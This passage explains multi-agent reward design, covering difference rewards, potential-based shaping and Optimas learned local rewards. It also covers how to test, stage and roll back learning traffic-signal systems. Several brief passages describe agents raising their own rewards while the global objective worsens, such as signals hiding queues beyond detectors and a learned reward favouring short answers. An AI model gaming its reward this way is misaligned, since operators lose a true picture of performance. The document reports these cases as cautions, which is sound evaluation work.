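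*Potential-based* shaping prevents this. The designer gives each state *s* a potential Φ(*s*), a number for how desirable it seems, and an agent that moves from *s* to *s′* receives the bonus

γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 1, an agent that moves from a state with a potential of 2 to one with a potential of 5 gains 3, and loses 3 if it goes back. Riding in circles therefore earns nothing. Earlier work had proved that such bonuses can change which equilibrium a group of agents reaches but cannot create or remove equilibria.

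Devlin and colleagues added these bonuses to difference rewards and tested the combination on 100 agents choosing among five sections of a beach. A section with *x* agents is worth *x* × exp(−*x*/7), so its value peaks at seven agents. The best arrangement puts seven agents on each of four sections and 72 on the fifth. By the formula, this totals about 10.3, compared with 5.7 for an even split of 20 per section. In the one-move version, agents did poorly when rewarded with the value of their own section, better with the global reward, and better still with difference rewards. Adding the bonuses to difference rewards made the agents converge 23.8 times faster and improved the final result.

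The hints in that test practically contained the answer, because they assigned each agent, by number, to a section in exactly the arrangement of 7, 7, 72, 7 and 7. The factor of 23.8 therefore measures how much time agents save when the designer already knows the solution. A misleading hint that favoured slightly overcrowded sections lowered final performance, although bad hints harmed agents with difference rewards less than agents with the global reward.

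Difference rewards serve whatever global objective the designer has written. In the best arrangement, they give the 72 agents on the crowded section no reason to leave, because each has a difference reward of about −0.0003 there and would get −0.024 by moving to a section with seven agents.

In a second test, Devlin and colleagues gave a much vaguer hint to four agents that explored a grid to observe four points of interest near its corners. The hint encouraged the agents to move away from the centre, where they started. On a 100 × 100 grid, it raised the performance of difference rewards by 196%. Agents rewarded only for their own observations also beat those given difference rewards without the hint on this grid, because four agents in so much space rarely got in one another's way and their own rewards were easier to learn from. Difference rewards are therefore most useful when agents compete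 for the same things.

Difference rewards also lack potential-based shaping's guarantee of leaving the equilibria unchanged. An agent cannot affect the subtracted term in a single round, but over several rounds the other agents may react to its earlier actions and so change the term. Devlin and colleagues note that there must be problems in which difference rewards alter the equilibria. Where that matters, they recommend keeping the global reward and using *G*(*z*₋ᵢ) as the potential. This method beat the global reward alone in both tests and required no hints from the designer.

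### Learning a reward for each component

When nobody can write the counterfactual as a formula, a system can learn to predict which local results will help the whole. *OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) does this for compound AI systems, which chain components such as language models and search tools. One component might rewrite a question, another look up documents, and a third write the answer, but only the final answer gets a global score.

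Optimas gives each component its own local reward function, which scores the component's output in the light of its input. A language model with a separate output layer for each component calculates these scores. The system trains them as follows:

1. It runs the chain as far as the component in question and generates two different outputs there.
2. It runs the rest of the chain several times from each output and averages the global scores.
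3. It labels the output with the higher average *y*⁺ and the other *y*⁻.
4. It adjusts the local reward *r* to reduce the loss −log σ(*r*(*y*⁺) − *r*(*y*⁻)), where σ converts the gap into a probability between 0 and 1.

The loss is 0.31 if the local reward gives the better output 2 and the worse one 1, and 1.31 if those scores are swapped. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so the local reward must rank outputs correctly but need not predict the global score. This is a learned form of factoredness, in which everything before the component is held fixed and the effects of everything after it are averaged.

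Optimas then improves one component at a time, using whatever method suits that component, such as rewriting a prompt or training a model. It accepts a change only if the global score rises on a small set of test cases. Each accepted change can make the other components' local rewards inaccurate. For example, a better document search may change which rewritten questions work best. Optimas therefore collects a few new comparisons after each change and updates the local rewards without retraining them from scratch.

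The researchers tested it on five tasks against other ways of tuning such systems. The table compares it with the best alternative on each task, which for coding was the untuned system.

| Task | Measure | Best alternative | Optimas | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a shopper's next product | Accuracy (%) | 21.9 | 24.2 | 10.7% |
| Medical questions | Accuracy (%) | 67.9 | 69.1 | 1.8% |
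| Biomedical search | Rank of the right result (100 is best) | 41.4 | 50.5 | 22.1% |
| Questions that need several documents | Overlap with the right answer (100 is best) | 44.9 | 50.5 | 12.4% |
| Writing code | Tests passed (%) | 36.7 | 38.9 | 6.1% |

Optimas's average gain over the best alternative for each task is 10.6%. Wu and colleagues report 11.92% because they calculated the gains for shopping and coding against results that were not the best in their table. The shopping result is also uncertain because the best alternative's score varied by 2.65 points between runs, more than the 2.35 points separating it from Optimas. Optimas was the only method that improved performance on all five tasks, although the researchers tried two of the alternatives on only one task each. It used about as many full runs of each system as the two main prompt-tuning methods.

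On new pairs of outputs, the learned rewards scored the one with the better global result higher 78% of the time on average, ranging from 65% for medical questions to 91% for code. A general-purpose language model asked to judge the outputs was right 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. In separate tests on two components, more accurate local rewards led to better global scores. But a reward that ranks 22% of pairs wrongly can still favour harmful changes, so the check on the global score is necessary.

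One learned reward also came to favour short answers to questions that needed several documents, because the global objective scored answers by their word overlap with a brief correct answer. Training had aligned the component with that score, regardless of whether users preferred short answers.

Wu and colleagues prove, under fairly strong conditions, that the method converges to a configuration that no change to a single component can improve. Difference rewards can leave a system at the same kind of equilibrium.

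### A study in which learned rewards did not help

Akella (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*. Three simulated agents had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding. In one version, each agent had a small neural network that learned extra rewards from local observations. In another, the agents learned independently without this network. A third, MAPPO, let the agents act separately but trained them with a central network that had access to the whole situation.

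| Method | Final reward | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned local rewards | −24.20 | 0.888 |
| Independent learners | −23.19 | 0.960 |
| Central training (MAPPO) | 1.92 | 0.273 |

The agents without central training covered over three times as many landmarks, but their rewards were far lower. Akella calls this a coordination paradox and argues that learned local rewards cannot overcome the limits of decentralised learning.

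The numbers do not support so strong a claim. According to the paper, the environment only subtracts reward, for the agents' distances from the landmarks and for collisions, so the total can never be positive. MAPPO's score of 1.92 must include something else, perhaps the bonuses the study added for approaching and covering landmarks. If the other methods' scores did not include the same bonuses, the scores cannot be compared. The paper's text describes the same hand-written bonuses for every method, but its table of settings lists them only for MAPPO and the independent learners. The text also gives one learning rate for all three methods, while the table gives MAPPO a higher one.

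Other figures are just as hard to reconcile. Akella reports that MAPPO's returns at the start of training ranged from about −20 to +19, so at least one untrained team scored far better than the trained ones. The paper gives the 26.12-point gap between MAPPO and the learned rewards as 2.84 standard deviations, but with the reported spreads of 0.87 and 0.09 it should be about 42. Each method had only three runs, on a single task, and no method covered even one landmark on average.

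The formula printed in the paper adds up each agent's distance from its *nearest* landmark. With that formula, three agents gathered at one landmark would be penalised only for colliding, not for leaving two landmarks uncovered. If the program used it, coverage and reward measured different things, and a gap between them would be unsurprising.

Optimas also trains its local rewards differently, by comparing outputs according to their effect on the global score. Akella's reward networks learned together with the agents they rewarded, and the paper describes no step that checks the extra rewards against the team's result. These rewards were not potential-based, so they could have encouraged agents to collect extra reward without improving that result. Akella's study is a reasonable warning about using learned rewards without such a check, but it is not evidence of a fundamental limit.

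### What a misstated reward can cost

Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, calculate how much accuracy a system can lose when local rewards only approximate the global one. They consider language-model agents that each write one part of an answer. Each part receives a reward between 0 and 1, and the average of these rewards stands in for the true global reward. α is the largest gap between this average and the true reward over all questions and answers.

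If the agents learn to within *e* of the best possible average reward, their true result is at most *e* + 2α below the true optimum. The 2α covers the worst case, in which the averaged reward is α too high for what the agents do and α too low for the best alternative.

To guarantee a result within ε of the optimum, the agents must therefore reduce their learning error to ε − 2α. The number of examples they need grows roughly with 1/(ε − 2α)². Suppose the operator wants to be within 0.1 of the optimum:

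| Largest misstatement α | Learning error allowed | Examples needed, relative to α = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 2.8 |
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 25 |
| 0.05 | 0 | No guarantee |

These figures leave out a logarithmic term that raises them slightly. They help in deciding whether to divide a task whose parts are not quite independent. Smaller agents have fewer parameters to learn, so they need fewer examples. If each agent has a quarter as many parameters as a single agent for the whole task, dividing the task keeps its advantage in the formula as long as α is at most about a quarter of ε, or 0.025 here. But the formula compares upper limits on the number of examples, so the approach with the better guarantee may still learn more slowly in practice.

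Su and Wu ran small tests on artificial data and school mathematics problems. Separate agents needed fewer examples to learn when the parts of a task were independent, but a single agent did better when later parts depended on earlier ones.

The bound applies only if each local reward depends on that agent's part alone. In the shared-resource example, the average of ten users' shares (counting zero for anyone who stays out) is a tenth of the total, so α is zero if the global reward is also a tenth of the total. But if each user maximises their own share, all ten enter and lose more than a quarter of the possible output. As with the Braess drivers, the local rewards add up correctly, but each user's choice changes the others' rewards, so selfish users do not maximise the average in Su and Wu's theorem.

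A local reward can also be useful when α is large. For example, a reward that is always 0.3 too high has an α of at least 0.3 but ranks every output correctly, which is all that Optimas requires. Even when α is small, two outputs can be ranked in the wrong order if their true rewards differ by less than 2α.

Operators will rarely know α, because it depends on the worst case among all possible answers. Testing a sample of answers shows only that α is at least as large as the biggest gap found. The theory also assumes independent examples from an unchanging source, but in a live system each action affects the situations that follow.

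## Testing whether the whole system has improved

Agents learn to raise their own rewards, so rising rewards show only that they are learning. An operator has to measure the global objective separately, even when the agents are rewarded for the right thing. In the landmark experiment, the team with by far the highest reward covered the fewest landmarks.

In road traffic, the two measures nearly always differ. *A Semi Centralized Training Decentralized Execution Architecture* (2025) explains that the usual aim is to shorten average travel time across the network, which a signal cannot observe when it makes a decision. Signals therefore learn from substitutes, such as the queues at their own junctions. In *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a simulation of seven signals in Atlanta, each signal's reward counts the delay on its own approaches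 and excludes delay at earlier junctions. This keeps main-road traffic from outweighing the side streets, but it also means that a signal's reward does not fall when the cars it releases have to wait at the next junction.

### A trial with better rewards and longer journeys

Suppose a city lets eight traffic signals learn for a month. Each signal's reward is 100 minus two points for every car its detectors count in the queue. The mean reward rises from 70 to 78, but cameras at the edges of the network show that the average delay per journey has also risen, from 40 to 46 seconds.

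The rewards imply that the average queue at each signal has fallen from 15 cars to 11, or from 120 to 88 in total across the eight signals. In steady traffic, the number of cars waiting equals the number arriving per second times the average wait in seconds. If three cars enter the network every second, the average wait of 40 seconds before the trial means that 3 × 40 = 120 cars were waiting, and the detectors counted all of them. The average wait is now 46 seconds, so 3 × 46 = 138 cars are waiting, but the detectors count only 88. The other 50 must be queueing beyond the detectors, perhaps on a short road between two junctions.

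### What to compare the result with

The longer delays could also come from heavier traffic. To rule that out, the city can run the old fixed plans and the learned ones on the same demand in a simulator.

Fixed signal plans are easy to beat because they do not respond to traffic. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) also compares its learned controller with an actuated controller, which adjusts green times to the queues by a set rule. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026), a learned controller cut delays by 11% to 31%, depending on the traffic movement, compared with an optimised actuated controller. This is better evidence for learning than beating fixed plans, but the test used one simulated junction, so it cannot show whether several junctions would coordinate.

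Comparing the system with agents that choose at random is useful because some measures give decent scores however badly the agents coordinate. Comparing it with agents that learn independently shows whether a coordination method improves results enough to justify its extra messages and computation. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) recommends giving every method in a comparison the same amount of computation for tuning.

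If the problem is small enough, the operator can calculate the true optimum to see how much improvement is still possible, which none of these comparisons shows. In an example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), two agents share a payoff. A central controller gets 10 immediately, while independent Q-learners settle at 4. Anyone who saw only the steady 4 might think the agents had finished learning successfully.

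### Repeating the runs

Two runs of the same system can end differently because the agents explore at random, so researchers repeat the experiment with different random seeds, the numbers that start the random choices. Gorsane and colleagues recommend ten training runs and 95% confidence intervals. They examined 75 papers on cooperative learning and found that a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. The choice of tests can also affect how methods compare. One method clearly beat another across 14 maps from a popular computer-game benchmark, but the difference disappeared on six of those maps.

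Three runs are too few to find occasional failures reliably. *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio* (2026) tests a network of 196 simulated signals and usefully reports average queues and waiting times as well as rewards, but it uses only three seeds. If one run in ten ends badly, the chance of seeing no bad run is 73% with three runs and 35% with ten. It takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

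The same experiment shows that the best measure for judging a system may be a poor one for its agents to learn from. The signals performed well when they learned from local results, but performance collapsed when they all learned from the team's result.

To summarise results across tasks, Gorsane and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results. It is less sensitive to outliers, but it can hide bad runs that an operator would have to deal with. Suppose fixed plans give an average delay of 40 seconds, while eight of ten runs of the new system end with an average delay of 36 seconds and two end with 60. The interquartile mean is 36 seconds, which suggests a 10% improvement. The ordinary mean is 40.8 seconds, slightly worse than the fixed plans, and in one run in five the delay is 50% longer than under those plans. The worst runs therefore belong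 in the report beside the average.

Losses during learning also matter. Gorsane and colleagues base their main score on the best set of policies found in training, which suits a system that stops learning before release. Suppose instead that a traffic system learns in service, and its average delay is 55 seconds per journey for the first 20 days and 36 seconds from then on. If fixed plans would give an average delay of 40 seconds, the system adds 15 seconds to each journey for 20 days and then saves 4, so it takes another 75 days to break even. If traffic patterns change before then, the system may never make up the time drivers lost.

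### Finding the cause

The invented trial suggests that the signals' rewards leave out effects on others, but a poor equilibrium or oscillation could also be involved. Further simulator runs can show which of these causes are present.

**The city can freeze all learners but one.** It puts all eight signals back on their old plans and lets only signal 3 learn. Suppose signal 3's reward rises from 70 to 76 while the average delay rises from 40 to 42 seconds. No other signal has changed, so signal 3 is raising its own reward by delaying cars elsewhere in the network. Even if the average delay doesn't rise, signal 3 may still do harm once its neighbours send cars down the same road. The city should also start from the plans at the end of the trial and put one signal at a time back on its old plan. If the average delay and that signal's reward both fall, its reward leaves out some of the delay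 it causes.

**Changing several agents together can reveal a poor equilibrium.** Starting again from the final plans, the simulator tries changes and judges them by average delay alone. If no single change reduces average delay but a joint change does, the signals are at a poor equilibrium. With ten plans per signal, there are 72 single changes and 2,268 changes to pairs. Failing to find a better pair does not rule out a poor equilibrium, since *Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that some improve only if every agent changes at once.

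With staggered updates, all eight signals learn, but only one at a time may change its plan. If the swings stop and the delay falls, the signals were reacting to one another's simultaneous changes.

| Run | Missing effect on others | Poor equilibrium | Oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent learns, the rest stay frozen | Its reward rises while the system gets worse | From the final settings, it finds no improvement | The swings stop |
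| Several agents change together | Some single changes already help the system but lower an agent's own reward | A joint change helps where no single change did | The swings return when all the agents resume learning |
| Agents take turns to update | The result stays poor | The result stays poor | The swings shrink and the result improves |

The agents must take turns in the last run, because irregular timing is not enough to ensure that they stop oscillating. *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing* (2015) proves that if a game has two or more equilibria and each agent always has a single best response, agents that update asynchronously may oscillate forever.

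Simultaneous updates do not always cause oscillation either. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2025) proves that two players with enough actions quickly end up alternating between two combinations of actions, but in its simulations, groups of three or more players usually settled quickly at an equilibrium. An operator should therefore check the records for oscillation before blaming the timing of updates.

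### Tests under change

A system that does well in steady conditions may have learned to handle only those conditions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* tested a learned controller that handled trip patterns similar to those in its training but did worse when the patterns changed substantially.

The city could double the traffic from one direction, switch off a signal for an hour, and add a signal that has learned nothing. For each test, it should record the longest delays and the time until delays return to their earlier level, then repeat the disturbance with the fixed plans. It should test a change of objective separately, because a robust system is not necessarily flexible. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government on agents that use language models,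 also recommends introducing faults between agents, such as late replies, corrupted messages and contradictory results. These tests are meant to show whether the system stops a fault from spreading, amplifies it or recovers from it.

They also advise starting with few agents and a small range of actions, then adding more. Results from eight signals may not apply to sixteen, because the number of pairs rises from 28 to 120. Reid and colleagues warn that the number of possible states grows so fast that researchers resort to simplified simulations, which differ widely from what happens in service.

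An adaptive system that is tested repeatedly can become too closely fitted to its tests. *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems* (Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues, 2018) proposes that the tests evolve too, through a search for cases that the current system handles badly. It also recommends keeping the final test as separate as possible from the cases used in development, and continuing to test during operation. Few benchmarks follow systems for that long. According to the survey *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), benchmarks rarely measure whether experience at runtime leads to lasting improvements in how a system organises its work.

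### A population of individually tested agents

Testing each agent separately would take far fewer resources, but Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* that it cannot reveal the state of the population. They simulated 100 agents that exchanged yes-or-no opinions on issues in pairs. After each exchange, the receiver revised its opinion and its trust in the sender. Each agent also had one of two labels, A or B, unrelated to the issues.

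Some agents were biased. They treated a message from an agent with the same label as closer to their own opinion than it was, and a message from the other group as further away. In some simulations, this bias was reversed. The researchers varied the strength of the bias and the share of biased agents over a grid of 300 × 300 points, with two runs of about five million exchanges at each point.

Four kinds of population emerged:

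- With little or no bias, the agents split into two camps that distrusted each other, but the camps had nothing to do with the labels.
- When most agents favoured their own label, trust and opinions both followed the labels.
- When fewer agents had a strong bias, trust followed the labels but opinions did not.
- When enough agents favoured the other label, no consistent camps formed.

The strength of an individual agent's bias did not determine how closely a population's opinions followed labels. On a scale from −1 to 1, runs with 40 agents scored 0.597 when every agent had a bias of 0.5, but only 0.033 when about half had a bias of 1. An audit of one biased agent from each population would have found the stronger bias in the second population, even though its opinions hardly followed the labels.

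An audit of many agents could also estimate how common the bias was, and someone with a good model of the interactions might then predict the result. The unbiased populations are harder to assess by auditing individuals, because they polarised even though every agent would pass a test for bias. Caticha and colleagues detected the polarisation by averaging over all pairs of agents, for example by measuring how far agents trusted those they agreed with. These measures changed little with population size. When the population grew from 40 to 60 agents, the two measures involving labels changed by at most 0.02.

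The agents were simple mathematical models. The researchers also checked the learning rule against a language model. Its opinions moved in the predicted direction in 94.7% of 550 measurements, and its trust did so in 86.0% of 712. But they tested one model's individual responses and did not simulate a population of language models. The agents also had no global objective, so the study gives a reason to test whole populations but does not show how often self-optimising systems fail in this way.

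### Tuning on ten questions and testing on 890

*MULTILOOP* (Gottesman, Yona and colleagues, 2026) tested two complete systems on questions that required several steps of online research. One was a single language-model agent with search and other tools. In the other, a coordinating agent divided the work among subagents with the same tools.

A separate coding agent tuned each system over ten rounds, using ten questions that all the untuned systems had failed. It read records of the system's attempts, looked for recurring mistakes and edited the instructions and code around the language model. The researchers then tested the tuned systems on 890 other questions, counting an answer as correct only if it was complete and contained no errors.

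| System | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 68.69% | 65.54% |
| Multi-agent system | 67.27% | 71.88% |
| Multi-agent system, tuning limited to instructions | 67.27% | 64.62% |

Tuning harmed the single agent because one edit cut off tool results after 30,000 characters, a limit that did not suit the wider set of questions. The multi-agent system improved mainly because of a new tool for downloading files and stricter instructions on formatting answers. Poor division of work among its agents was common both before and after tuning, so the better overall score did not mean that the agents coordinated better.

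After tuning, the multi-agent system's subagents took 250 steps per question instead of 152, and the average cost rose from $4.25 to $7.15. Gottesman and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from this extra computation. Each score has a 95% confidence interval of slightly more than two percentage points either way. The single agent's intervals before and after tuning overlap, so its decline is less certain than the multi-agent system's gain. The intervals also don't measure how much the results would vary if the coding agent tuned each system again from the start.

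MULTILOOP tuned the systems before deployment, and they did not learn while answering the 890 questions. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about losses during live learning, drifting conditions or agents that adapt to one another at the same time. Several of its precautions still apply to runtime learning. An operator should test on situations the agents have not learned from, compare the system with its own earlier version, and count the extra computation. A live system also needs a record of every version and its score, which MULTILOOP kept so that the tuning process could return to an earlier version.

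### Staged release and a way back

After testing in the simulator, the learned controllers can run alongside the existing ones, recording what they would do but not controlling anything. This reveals strange choices, but not how those choices would affect other agents. The next step is a small live trial with a few signals at a quiet time of day.

A change that succeeds in a small trial may fail in a larger one. The Braess shortcut, for example, did harm only once many drivers used it. The global objective therefore needs to be tested again each time the trial is enlarged. Comparing learning signals with their unchanged neighbours can mislead, because the learning signals may be shifting their queues to those neighbours. It is safer to switch the whole area between the old and new plans on different days and compare the average delays.

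Limiting a learner's actions reduces the harm a bad decision can do. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, the learner chose only the length of each green phase, while the order of phases and the three-second yellow lights stayed fixed. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a filter in a simulation of cars merging onto a motorway. If the learner proposes an action that breaks the current safety condition, the filter substitutes the available action with the lowest predicted risk. If the system is still learning, its records must show which action it took, or the agent may attribute the substitute's result to the action it proposed.

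*Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes how engineers trained agents in a simulator, then installed them in March 2024 to control 67 variable speed limits along 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville. The system blocked invalid actions, and safety guards could override the agents, which were in control up to 98% of the time. Over six months and about 28 million trips, warnings about slow traffic ahead became 14% more accurate, and the delay in responding to unexpected congestion fell by 75%. The crash rate fell by 26%, but that figure is preliminary and comes from one road.

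Gabor and colleagues recommend allowing less adaptation after installation than in the laboratory, and even less during operation, with human supervision for any drastic change. Reid and colleagues add that supervisors need the authority to stop agents and undo their actions, because the power to approve a change is of little use once the change has gone wrong.

The city should set the rule for restoring the old plans before the release. For example, it might restore them if, for 15 minutes, average delay stays more than 10% above its usual level for that time of day. In the invented trial, the rise from 40 to 46 seconds would have triggered this rule. A rule based on the signals' rewards would not have been triggered, because the rewards were rising.

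All eight signals should return to the saved configuration together, because a mixture of old and new plans may never have been tested. The city also has to pause learning or restore the earlier value estimates. Otherwise, the signals may choose the bad plans again at the next update. The city should retest the saved configuration from time to time, because plans that were safe last year may not suit current traffic.
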